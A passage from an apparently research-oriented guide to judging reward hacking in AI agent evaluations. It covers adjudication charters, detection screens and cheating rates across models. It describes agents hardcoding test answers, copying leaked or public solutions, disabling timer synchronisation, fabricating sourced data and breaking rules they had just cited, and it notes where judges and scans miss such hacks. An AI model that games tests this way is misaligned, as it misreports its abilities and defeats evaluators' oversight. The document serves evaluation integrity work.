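|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong program that quits early with a success signal | Yes | Fail | Hack |
| Correct program with a quit command that never runs | Yes | Pass | No hack |
| Correct program whose output format trips the strict evaluator | No | Fail | No hack |
| Program that stores the answers to the known tests | No | Pass | No hack |
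| Working program copied from a leaked solution | No | Pass | No hack |

The last two verdicts are wrong if the task was meant to measure programming. Stored answers pass because both evaluators use the same test inputs, and Hu and colleagues report that such hardcoding accounts for most of the Qwen models' passes on the strict evaluator. Fresh inputs can expose hardcoding. On OWE-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon wrote special shortcuts for publicly known functions in seven runs, and all seven failed the hidden checks. However, fresh inputs may add little to a good reviewer's judgment. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, reports that a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests brought only minimal improvement.

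No set of inputs will expose a copied solution that works. The test by Hu and colleagues examines the submission, but the only trace of the copying may be in the log of the agent's actions. This seriously limits the test's general use, because access to existing solutions was among the most common exploits in Luo and colleagues' audit.

Hu and colleagues checked 400 submissions that the test had labelled as hacks, and all 400 were. This suggests that the test rarely labels a legitimate submission as a hack, at least for the two mechanisms in the sample. They did not report a similar check of the submissions it had labelled as legitimate, so the number of missed hacks is unknown.

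A more direct way to establish cause is to remove the suspicious code, leave everything else unchanged and run the original verifier again. If the submission still passes, the exploit was unnecessary. This test doesn't work when the agent has read an answer, because the reviewer can't remove what the agent learned and can only compare what it read with what it submitted. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, the agent's submission shared 78% of its identifiers (the names of functions and variables) with a solution it had opened. Such overlap is strong evidence of copying when the names are unusual, but two programmers who independently fix the same small bug may also write nearly the same code.

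### Seven hard cases

The next table applies four of the definitions to cases that reviewers are likely to meet. Luo and colleagues ruled on the first four cases. The other entries follow from the wording of each definition, and the evaluators might disagree with some of them.

| Case | METR | Hamin and Edelman | Luo and colleagues | Cole and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies the project's own version of the test file it had to write | Cheating | Cheating | Violation | Unclear: recovering an answer counts, reusing public code does not |
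| Agent tunes its output to a leaked part of the answer | Cheating | Cheating | Violation | Exploit attempt; score becomes zero |
| Agent writes correct tests but puts them in the wrong file | Not cheating | Not cheating | Unearned | No attempt |
| Agent claims to have checked a fact in a source that did not contain it | Not cheating | Not cheating | Unearned | Separate record for false claims |
| Agent looks up a public solution and the rules are silent | Unclear | Cheating | Violation only if the use was unauthorised | Allowed, with a separate record if it searched for the benchmark |
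| Agent moves work outside the timed function | Cheating if this exploits the timer | Cheating if the time no longer measures the intended ability | Violation if the agent knew | Exploit attempt if the purpose is clear |
| Agent looks at the answer, then solves the task honestly | Cheating if the look helped | Cheating if the look helped | Legitimate by the general definition, unearned as a "gaming attempt" | Exploit attempt; score stands if nothing from the answer reached the submission |

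In the leaked-answer case, the user had disclosed the first six characters of the correct result. The agent processed some data with a constant it had made up, and the output began with those six characters. Nothing in the task justified the constant. All four definitions agree on this case, and they would probably agree on most of the blatant hacks that evaluators publish.

The case of the misplaced tests is harder to judge than Luo and colleagues' ruling suggests. If the instructions named the right file, the agent failed to follow them, and the pass is unearned on a task that measures careful work to a specification. If only the grading criteria named it, the pass looks legitimate, because the agent could not have known where to put the tests and showed that it could write them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the case points to a problem with the task's specification or its verifier.

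When an agent makes false claims, the legitimacy of its success depends on whether the made-up information affected its answer. In the artwork run, no evidence showed that the invented details had produced the pass. Another agent asked for historical weather data and got an error message. It then made up three temperatures, attributed them to Japan's weather agency and used one in the calculation that the grader checked. Luo and colleagues called that a violation.

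The definitions differ most on whether an agent may use public solutions, and much of the difference comes from the tasks. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5 looked up walkthroughs of old hacking challenges, from which it could copy the flag without doing any hacking. Cole and colleagues chose tasks that still require plenty of engineering after an agent draws on public work. Where they tried the closest public tools, none scored above 0.259 out of 1. It therefore makes sense for them to allow what CAISI counts as cheating. However, one of their tasks requires a program that can turn unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models, and ten runs instead submitted programs that returned stored public examples. Cole and colleagues counted these as attempts at reward hacking, though they called them the least clear-cut kind.

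Whether a speedup is legitimate depends on what the measured time represents. An agent might build a large lookup table when its program starts, before the clock begins, so that each timed call is nearly instant. This is ordinary engineering if real users would start the program once and call the function a million times, but it saves them no time if they would restart the program for every call. o3's graphics program switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, which saves no time however the program is used.

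If an agent sees the answer and then writes its own solution, it may be impossible to tell from the final code whether the success was legitimate. The hard part of many bug fixes is finding the fault, and a glance at the official fix reveals it even if the agent then writes every line itself. The order of events can help. An agent that had a working solution before it looked, and copied nothing afterwards, has shown that it could do the task. If it looked first, a reviewer usually cannot know what it would have done otherwise. CAISI had an easier case to judge, in which Claude Opus 4 viewed later changes to a project but never the fix for its own task, and CAISI did not count this among the successes due to cheating.

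### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer can decide most surface passes by asking the following questions in order.

1. **What ability did the task's author want to measure?** The answer should fit in one sentence and come from the task's documents, not from the run under review. "Make this training script faster" is too loose if the real interest is in whether the agent can optimise training.
2. **Does the submission meet the instructions, whatever the verifier reported?** If it does not, the pass is unearned, and the reviewer goes straight to the last question. Requirements that appear only in the grading criteria should not count against the agent.
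3. **Did the agent use a leaked answer, a weakness in the grading, a forbidden method or a shortcut that did the tested work for it?** If not, the pass is legitimate. An unusual method is no reason to reject it.
4. **Did that make the difference?** For suspicious code, remove it and run the verifier again. For an answer the agent saw, check what it had working beforehand and compare the submission with what it read. If the pass did not depend on the shortcut, it is legitimate, though the attempt still belongs in any record of behaviour. Otherwise the pass is unearned.
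5. **Do the agent's actions show that it was exploiting the evaluation or knowingly breaking a rule?** If so, the unearned pass is a reward hack. If not, it stays unearned without that label.

If the evidence or the rules do not settle one of these questions, the run is contested, and the reviewer should record which question is unsettled. If it is the first, the task's author usually has to clarify the task. If it is the fourth, someone may need to run the agent again with the shortcut blocked. Adding reviewers will not help much if they cannot tell from the log what the agent would have done without the shortcut.

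## Writing the charter before the runs

Even careful reviewers will meet runs they cannot settle from the log and rules that two sensible people read differently. Before anyone has seen results, the evaluator writes a charter to decide how to handle these cases. ICH, the international council that sets common standards for drug trials, recommends that judging committees have written procedures and relevant expertise, manage conflicts of interest, and document their decisions. Agent evaluators need all of these, plus a way to deal with exploits nobody foresaw.

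### Why the timing matters

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A has 50 undisputed passes and another 10 that it got by calling a public library that handled most of the task. Model B has 52 undisputed passes and another 6 that it got by building a lookup table before the timer started. An evaluator could reasonably accept or reject either shortcut.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
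|---|---|---|
| Allow both shortcuts | 60 | 58 |
| Allow libraries only | 60 | 52 |
| Allow lookup tables only | 50 | 58 |
| Allow neither | 50 | 52 |

Model A wins if the rules allow libraries; otherwise, Model B wins. Reasonable arguments support either rule, so an evaluator who writes it after seeing the totals can choose the winner, perhaps without noticing, even if they judge every run correctly.

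Real verdicts can move a result much further than this. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which the model's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers threw out the reward hacks.

The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is draft guidance for committees that see a trial's results while it is running. The agency wants each committee's procedures written in a charter, partly because people who have seen interim results might make changes that bias the trial. It says members should agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. For an agent evaluation, the safest deadline for the charter is the first scored run, because the verifier can return a score as soon as that run ends.

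Writing the charter early also helps preserve evidence. Seltzer and colleagues recommend judging cases during the trial, because committees often ask hospitals for more information and may not be able to get it months later. An agent's computing environment may disappear within minutes of the run ending, along with any network traffic that nobody arranged to save.

It is hard to write good rules without having seen any runs. The FDA's *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards* (2018) suggests that organisers of trials that measure outcomes from medical scans can test their forms and procedures in a pilot, using images that will not appear in the trial. Agent evaluators can similarly test their rules on an older model's runs, which will reveal many of the ambiguities in the tasks before the real evaluation begins.

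### What goes into a charter

Published outlines for clinical charters largely agree. Boston University's *Clinical Adjudication Committees* (2020) has a short outline that includes the reasons for adjudicating, the definitions, the source documents, how to assign cases to reviewers and how to handle disagreements. Applied Clinical Trials' *Endpoint Adjudication of Events Charter Template* (2016), written by an online group of practitioners, is longer and begins with a page for the members' dated signatures.

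Under the template, the committee decides whether reported events meet the trial's definitions. It does not weigh a drug's benefits against its risks unless the charter gives it that job and it has suitable members. Similarly, agent reviewers should judge only whether passes are legitimate, and someone else should decide whether the model is safe to release. The evaluator should also state which models and runs the charter covers, and whether the headline score will use the reviewers' verdicts or the verifier's original marks.

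For each task, the definitions should state the intended ability in one sentence and list the forbidden methods. The FDA warns that when many people draft a trial's technical documents, the details can end up redefining the outcome, so it wants a final check against the trial's protocol. The same thing could happen in the instructions for a language-model judge. If an engineer tells the judge to flag only runs in which the agent admits to cheating, the evaluation now requires intent, a condition nobody agreed to.

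Seltzer and colleagues recommend at least three committee members, preferably with several years' experience of the disease. They also want members who can reach a decision on limited data, because every case that a committee cannot judge weakens the trial's conclusions. A set of agent tasks may need several kinds of expert, since someone who can judge a graphics program may not be able to judge a network attack.

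They would have the charter list what each case file contains and which missing items would make a case impossible to judge. For an agent, the file should hold the instructions as the agent received them, the commands and their output, the network traffic, the final files and the verifier's result. If a task's answer is on the internet, a run without a network record may be impossible to judge. The template also lets reviewers ask for more material, which for an agent might mean a rerun with a loophole closed.

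ICH says a committee should typically be blinded even when the trial is not. The evaluator therefore has to decide what to remove from each file and who keeps the list linking runs to models.

The charter also needs a rule for split votes, such as requiring a majority or a unanimous verdict. *Sugammadex, neostigmine, and postoperative pulmonary complications*, a trial protocol, describes a committee with a manual for escalating uncertain diagnoses. The template suggests sorting disagreements into major and minor ones. For a capability score, a disagreement about whether a pass is legitimate is major. A disagreement about whether an unearned pass was a hack or an honest mistake is minor, though it would be major in a study of how often the agent cheats.

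The evaluator then adds the rule for treating disallowed successes and a list of planned sensitivity analyses. OpenAI argues that a capability estimate is much more useful when readers can see which successes the evaluator disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. An evaluator who lists the analyses in advance cannot quietly drop one whose result is awkward.

The FDA recommends locking each reader's verdict against changes and keeping it so that it can be compared with any later reading. It also asks for a full account of any computer assistance, and suggests that blinded outside readers check a sample of the computer's analyses. An evaluator who uses a language model as a judge should likewise record the model's version and instructions and have people check some of its verdicts.

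### Which mistake is worse

Reviewers can wrongly accept a hack or reject a legitimate success. A stricter standard usually lets fewer hacks through but rejects more legitimate successes. The right balance depends on how people will use the result. On a leaderboard, an accepted hack can place a model above a competitor that didn't hack. In a safety evaluation, a rejected success can make a dangerous model look less capable than it is, and its developer may release it with weak safeguards.

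OpenAI calls it a measurement failure when a model can't show what it can do because of a small budget or poor tools that the evaluator could have avoided. Wrongly rejecting real successes also leads the evaluator to underestimate the model's ability.

A little arithmetic shows how the costs set the standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a pass is legitimate. Let *A* be the cost of accepting an unearned pass and *R* the cost of rejecting a legitimate one. Accepting the pass has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is cheaper when

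*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If a leaderboard's organisers consider an accepted hack three times as harmful as a rejected success, they should accept a pass only when it is more than 75% likely to be legitimate. If safety evaluators consider a rejected success four times as harmful as an accepted hack, their threshold is 20%. A run that is 50% likely to be legitimate would then be rejected by the leaderboard but count as a success in the safety evaluation. Reviewers cannot estimate such probabilities precisely, so a charter would normally state the standard in words and set a default for runs that remain unclear.

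| Use of the result | Worse mistake | Default for an unclear run |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models on a leaderboard | Accepting a hack | No credit |
| Checking whether a model has a dangerous ability | Rejecting real ability | Counts as a success |
| Counting how often a model cheats | Missing a hack | Reported as suspected, separately from confirmed hacks |

Medicine has precedents for such lopsided standards. The FDA says that stopping a trial early for harm usually takes less proof than stopping it early for benefit. The RECORD trial also had a default rule for unclear cases, which counted unexplained deaths as cardiovascular.

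False alarms from the safety default can delay useful models, and people may stop believing the warnings. The default should therefore apply only to runs that reviewers cannot settle, not to confirmed hacks. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts as successes, its estimate went far beyond the range its tasks can measure. But METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

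The leaderboard default need not penalize inventive solutions. It applies only if a reviewer has found a specific shortcut in the log and the reviewers cannot tell whether the rules allowed it or whether the agent would have succeeded without it.

It is best for reviewers to mark each run as legitimate, unearned or unclear, and for an analyst to apply the default to the unclear runs afterwards. A leaderboard and a safety evaluation can then use the same verdicts, and readers can see how many runs the default decided.

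### Changing the rules once runs exist

Models will find exploits that no charter lists. The general definition already covers many of these, so the rules do not need to change. For example, if an agent finds a new way to read the expected answer, reviewers can reject the pass and add the method to their list of examples. The rules need an amendment when they do not address a method at all, or when they give a result that plainly defeats the purpose of the task.

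Evaluators often discover an exploit while reading one model's runs, and correcting only that model's score can distort its comparison with other models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Model A has 60 passes and Model B has 55. A reviewer notices that four of Model A's passes relied on answers from a leftover file that the rules didn't mention. Correcting only Model A's score cuts its lead from five tasks to one. But a search of Model B's runs turns up nine passes of the same kind, so the correct totals are 56 and 46, and Model A leads by ten.

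For changes to an imaging charter, the FDA recommends keeping a record and identifying any effect on the trial's important analyses. METR's practice offers a precedent for treating models alike. According to OpenAI, when METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up. An evaluator can combine these practices in a short procedure:

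1. Write down the new rule, the date, the reason, and which scores its authors had already seen.
2. Have someone who does not know how the change would affect each model approve the wording.
3. Search every model's runs for the same behaviour, including runs that raised no suspicion before.
4. Send the affected runs to blinded reviewers, and keep the original verdicts.
5. Publish the results under both the old and the new rules.

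The new result will often be the better estimate, since the old one may include obvious hacks. Publishing both results shows readers how much of the change came from the rules and how much from the models. In the clinical template, a new verdict simply replaces the old one when a hospital resubmits a case. That works when there is better evidence about one patient, but a changed rule can affect the whole comparison.

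Some amendments change what the task measures. The FDA gives the example of a new method for measuring tumours or other lesions, which can call the meaning of a trial's main outcome into question. Likewise, if an evaluator decides halfway through that a programming task should test original code and not the use of libraries, re-judging the existing runs may not be enough, because an agent that used a library might have written the code itself under the new instructions. The evaluator should rerun every model on the revised task, or leave the task out of the comparison if an older model is no longer available.

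### Independence and the developer's rights

Drug companies pay for trials and often help to design them. Seltzer and colleagues, some of whom worked for GlaxoSmithKline and other companies in the industry, accept that a sponsor may influence the definitions and procedures. But once the charter is signed and review has begun, they want the reviewers and the organisation that runs the committee to be completely independent of the sponsor. A model developer could have a similar role. It can point out that an instruction is ambiguous or that a method is standard practice, but it should do so before the runs and have no part in choosing the reviewers.

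Seltzer and colleagues would exclude people with large shareholdings, a board seat or close involvement in the trial. The FDA also warns against appointing people with strong views on the treatment to monitoring committees. For agents, that could rule out someone who has publicly staked their reputation on a model's abilities. Task authors know best what a task was meant to measure, but they may be slow to admit that it has a loophole. They can explain the task to the reviewers without voting.

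Trials differ on how much independence blinded reviewers need. The protocol *Avoiding routine gastric residual volume measurement in neonatal critical care* allows people involved in the trial to serve, on the grounds that blinding leaves little room for bias, but it doesn't let them judge babies from their own hospital. The three cardiologists in *Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention* are independent and are not allowed to share trial information even with the principal investigator. The stricter rule is safer for judging agents, because a developer's staff may recognise their own model from the way it writes.

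Developers should be able to contest verdicts, since they may know something the reviewers missed. When a hospital objects to a verdict and cites objective evidence, the clinical template suggests giving the reviewers the entire file again. An agent evaluator could likewise require the developer to cite the log or the instructions, then send the case to new reviewers with the developer's name removed.

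Appeals can bias a score even when each one is justified. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject five honest passes and wrongly accept five hacks. The errors cancel, so the total is right. If the developer successfully appeals the five rejections and stays silent about the five hacks, the total becomes five too high. In a safety evaluation, a developer might want a low score and contest the successes instead. The evaluator can reduce this bias by re-checking close verdicts that favored the developer too.

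A developer may also have rights over what the evaluator publishes. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post of June 2026. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, and that it can freely publish the parts based only on public information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

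OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. The evaluators must get written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy and never makes payment depend on the results.

These terms matter for contested runs because the log of an unreleased model is one of its outputs, so the developer can withhold the evidence readers would need to check a verdict. A review for factual accuracy could also turn into an argument about whether a run was a hack. METR's account gives no sign that OpenAI abused its position, but readers cannot see what a developer has blocked elsewhere. The evaluator and developer can limit the problem by agreeing before testing that the developer may remove secrets but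 not verdict counts, and that any dispute about a verdict goes through the appeals process. If the developer refuses, the evaluator should tell readers which rights the developer kept.

### A specimen charter

This sample charter is for a hypothetical safety evaluation with 120 software tasks. For a leaderboard, the evaluator would change the standard of proof so that unclear runs earn no credit.

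| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | To find out whether each model can do work that calls for stronger safeguards. Reviewers judge surface passes from all listed models. They do not decide how dangerous a model is. |
| Definitions | A pass is legitimate if it shows the task's stated ability by allowed means. An annex gives the ability and forbidden methods for each task. |
| Members | The evaluator appoints five reviewers, with relevant expertise for every type of task. Developers have no say. |
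| Conflicts of interest | Reviewers have no financial ties to a tested developer or its direct competitors. Nobody votes on a task they wrote. |
| Evidence | Instructions, commands and outputs, network traffic, final files and the verifier's result. Reviewers may request a rerun. |
| Blinding | A coordinator removes model and developer names and keeps the key until all verdicts are final. |
| Votes | Two reviewers separately choose legitimate, unearned or unclear, and write down their reasons. |
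| Disputes | If they differ, a third reviewer votes and the majority decides. If all three differ, they discuss the run. Without a majority after that, it is unclear. |
| Standard of proof | Reviewers reject a pass only on clear evidence. Unclear runs count as successes. |
| Treatment rule | Unearned passes count as failures. |
| Sensitivity analyses | Recalculate the result with all unclear runs as failures, and again with the verifier's original marks. |
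| Appeals | Developers have ten working days and must cite evidence. New blinded reviewers decide, and also re-check split verdicts that favoured the developer. |
| Amendments | Date and explain each change, apply it to every model, re-judge earlier runs and publish both results. |
| Records and publication | Keep every original vote. Developers may remove secrets but not verdict counts. The evaluator discloses their review rights. |
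| Signatures | The evaluator and all reviewers sign and date the charter before the first scored run. |

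## Finding the runs that need a judgment

The rules in a charter only help with runs that someone examines, and reading a few logs at random will probably miss rare hacks. If 1% of runs contain a hack, a reviewer who reads 20 runs at random has an 82% chance of finding no hacks.

Evaluators therefore screen the runs and send the suspicious ones to reviewers. It is usually better to flag too many runs than too few, because a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a missed hack may never get another look. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests starting with "overzealous" reviewer models that flag, for example, any internet search, and narrowing the criteria once people have checked the results.

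### Scans, hidden tests and model judges

The simplest screen is a text search of the logs. In *Every Model Cheats*, an audit of hacking tasks for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) searched for commands that read a flag file, web searches that named a hacking competition, and attempts to open the evaluation's own files. Luo and colleagues also searched for commands that read a project's version history, and compared what the agent saw there with what it submitted.

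Text searches work equally well at any point in a long transcript, but they find only the patterns someone thought to list. They also don't account for context, so a search for flag file reads can match both an agent that cheats by reading one on its own machine and an agent that does its task by reading one on the server it was told to hack.

An evaluator can also look for implausibly high scores. If a training script finishes in two seconds when a good engineer's version takes 150, someone should read the log. The same goes for a model that passes an eight-hour task after repeatedly failing one-hour tasks of the same kind. But this method can flag a brilliant legitimate solution and miss a hack that earns an ordinary score. It is also little use for a single run on a task graded only pass or fail.

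*EvilGenie* compares several other methods. It gave coding agents 154 difficult contest problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. It secretly held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The table covers OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all commercial agents running 2025 models.

| Method | What it flags | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
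| Held-out tests | Programs that pass the visible tests but fail a hidden one | Missed three partial solutions that passed everything; flagged four honest programs |
| Edit detection | Any change to the test files | Missed all hardcoded answers; flagged Gemini for deleting a test script after its correct solution had passed |
| GPT-5 as judge | Final code that looks like a hack or a partial solution | Two misses and three false alarms on Codex and Claude Code, mostly on problems with faulty tests |
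| Human review | Hacks among the runs that another method flagged | Only spot checks of the other runs |

Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, and three were partial solutions, such as a program that computes the answer for small cases but returns a fixed answer for large ones. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial solutions passed the hidden tests as well, because those tests covered the problem poorly.

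Edit detection found nothing in the Codex and Claude Code runs, although both agents had hardcoded answers. The GPT-5 judge did much better, raising one false alarm and missing no known hacks on problems with sound tests. But people fully reviewed only the 27 submissions that the automatic methods had singled out, so a hack that escaped every method would probably not be counted as a miss. The judge also read only the problem and the final code, which would not show whether the agent had copied its solution.

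Judges have a harder time with long agent runs than with short contest programs. *EvilGenie* cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which the judge missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of other runs. METR found hacks in about 2.3% of the runs. At those rates, a judge that read 1,000 runs would catch about 19 of 23 hacks and wrongly flag about 45 honest runs. Most flagged runs would be honest, so a flag should lead to a review before anyone lowers the score.

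Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed more in logs of over 100 messages, where it could overlook, for example, a search for flag files at step 200. They added the text search to catch what the judge missed. They had the judge recheck the runs on which the two methods disagreed, and sent any that were still unresolved to a person.

CAISI's tool has three models read each log and rate their confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10. It counts a log as a detection if the average is at least 5. A lower threshold would catch more hacks but also raise more false alarms. Hacking challenges hide their flags in many different ways, and the models had mistaken proper solutions for shortcuts. They became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution.

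Some evaluators have a judge read every pass. Luo and colleagues did this for all 3,810 passes in their audit and used the text scan only to point the judge to possible evidence. A hack that a narrow scan would miss still reaches the judge, but the judge can miss it too.

Evaluators who design their own tasks can also plant shortcuts whose use software can reliably detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with a well-known set of command-line tasks. This method gives a dependable count of how often agents use the planted shortcuts, but it cannot rule out that an agent found a different one, and it does not help with runs that already exist.

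### Three audits of the same benchmark

Published cheating rates depend heavily on how the auditors searched for cheating. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, and many of the solutions are online. CAISI reported cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and a 2026 audit called Meerkat, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, reported it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues then found it in 37.1% of passes when they gave agents no instruction against cheating. They conclude that the earlier audits underestimated the problem by an order of magnitude, but the three audits measured different things. The Meerkat details below come from Kouremetis and colleagues' summary.

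| | CAISI | Meerkat | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Old logs on 40 tasks | Successful Cybench runs | New runs on 23 medium-difficulty tasks |
| Models | Mostly older ones, up to GPT-5 | Four caught cheating | 22, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
| What counted | Finding the solution or flag online and passing because of it | Passing by finding a public solution or overwriting tests | Passing with any sign of attempted cheating in the log |
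| Cases | 4 | 16 | 78 |
| Divided by | All logs | 464 successful runs | 210 passes |
| Rate | 0.3% | 3.4% | 37.1% |

The different denominators explain only a small part of the gap. Kouremetis and colleagues' 210 passes came from 506 runs, so dividing by all runs, as CAISI did, would lower their rate from 37% to 15%, still about 50 times CAISI's.

The models and tools were different too. CAISI found three cases from GPT-5 and one from o3, which were among the newest models in its logs, and none from older models such as GPT-4o. CAISI's agents had to search the web through the command line or small Python programs, while Kouremetis and colleagues gave theirs dedicated tools for searching and reading web pages, which made it much easier to look up an answer.

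The audits also used different criteria for counting a run as cheated. CAISI counted a run only if cheating had produced the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the agent had searched for the challenge or its competition by name, or had looked for the flag in its own computing environment. If an agent searched in vain and then solved the challenge properly, the pass is legitimate, but Kouremetis and colleagues would count it as cheated, while CAISI would not.

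How hard each group searched for cheating probably mattered as well. CAISI used models to detect successful cheating and had people confirm it, but warns that it may have missed cases and calls its figure a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues combined a judge with a broad text search of every log.

They also suggest that other evaluators may have suppressed cheating by telling agents not to do it. This is a poor explanation for CAISI's low Cybench figure, because CAISI says its old instructions did not forbid looking up flags or solutions online.

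The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed. To find out, someone would have to run the same detector, with the same counting rule, on both sets of logs. Until then, 37.1% is good evidence that cheating can be common when agents have web search and no rule against using it, but weak evidence that CAISI missed 99 out of every 100 cases.

The rate of successful cheating varies between sets of tasks, even with the same tool and auditor. Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in 4.8% of logs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents exploit known software vulnerabilities. That is 16 times the Cybench rate. Much of the cheating on CVE-Bench came from a few tasks with loopholes that several models found.

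### What happened when agents were told not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues ran all 22 models on the same 23 tasks under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs. They excluded 23 Grok 4.20 runs because the model had mostly stopped without doing anything. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard instructions told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The severe instructions listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

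| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| All passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes with signs of cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Share of passes | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Average rate of clean passes | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The instructions cut cheating sharply, and agents solved more tasks without cheating. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 in the baseline condition to 25 in the severe condition, but runs in which the agent searched its own environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models started searching their environment this way only after the severe warning. In seven runs with the severe warning, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

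GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks in the baseline, only two of them cleanly, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. But under the standard instructions it passed eleven tasks, nine of them cleanly, so it could evidently pass many more tasks cleanly than it did in the baseline.

Whether all the baseline behaviour counts as cheating is also debatable. Nearly all of it involved web search, which the researchers had provided without restrictions. A pass that depended on a published solution is still unearned, but the agent may not have knowingly broken a rule. Clear instructions make these cases easier to judge, and CAISI found that its reviewer models raised fewer false alarms after it clarified its rules.

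Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks out of 23. In a shorter post, also called *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis says the instructions backfired on four models, but the full paper treats the small increases as noise.

### Rates across model generations

In Luo and colleagues' audit, hacking rose steeply and then fell. The figures below are for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. A task counts as hacked if any passing attempt contained a confirmed reward hack.

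| Model | Attempts per task | Hacked / passed tasks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 12 / 49 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 36 / 49 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 4 / 36 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 2 / 104 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 71 / 104 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 0 / 96 | 0% | 0–4% |

Swings this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, which gave it more opportunities to be caught, so the rise to Fable 5 may be steeper than it looks. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks, but that explains little of the later fall. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67%.

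The set-ups are a bigger problem for the comparison, because Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not make sure that every model had the same access to the internet or to a project's version history. Across all five benchmarks in the audit, hacks that used version history fell from 33 to 7 between the two Fable models, and from 84 to 1 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The newer models may have stopped looking for the answers, or they may no longer have been able to reach them. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment. The cause hardly matters to someone correcting a score, who has to find the hacked passes either way.

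Two other testers have compared models on more uniform terms. In July 2026, AISI reported no clear trend in attempted cheating on its hacking tasks as models became more capable. Constantin gives the rates of attempted cheating, including failed attempts, over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI checked its detector against cheating that people had found by hand, but still treats the rates as lower bounds. It also reviews logs by hand for its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating left in those results.

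Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. In early December 2026, it showed GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps between models mean little.

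Gray Swan also uses a broad definition. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but a capability evaluator would not look for it the way they would look for a stolen answer.

The same model can cheat at very different rates in different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol hacked 68% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it passed but attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's runs. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 56.5% of Kouremetis and colleagues' baseline runs and 14.1% of AISI's. The ranking of models can also change. Opus 4.7 cheated less often than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests but twice as often in the Dreadnode baseline. An evaluator therefore cannot use a published rate to estimate how many hacks a new set of runs contains, and has to audit those runs directly.

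### Auditing the passes nobody flagged

Suppose an evaluation has 400 surface passes and the screens flag 60 of them for reviewers to judge. The evaluator also draws 60 of the other 340 at random, and reviewers read them in full and find no hack. This sample is too small to conclude that the remaining 280 passes are clean.

If a share *h* of the unflagged passes are hacks, the chance that 60 random ones contain none is about (1 − *h*)^60. The largest plausible *h*, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

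(1 − *h*)^60 = 0.05, which gives *h* ≈ 3/60 = 5%.

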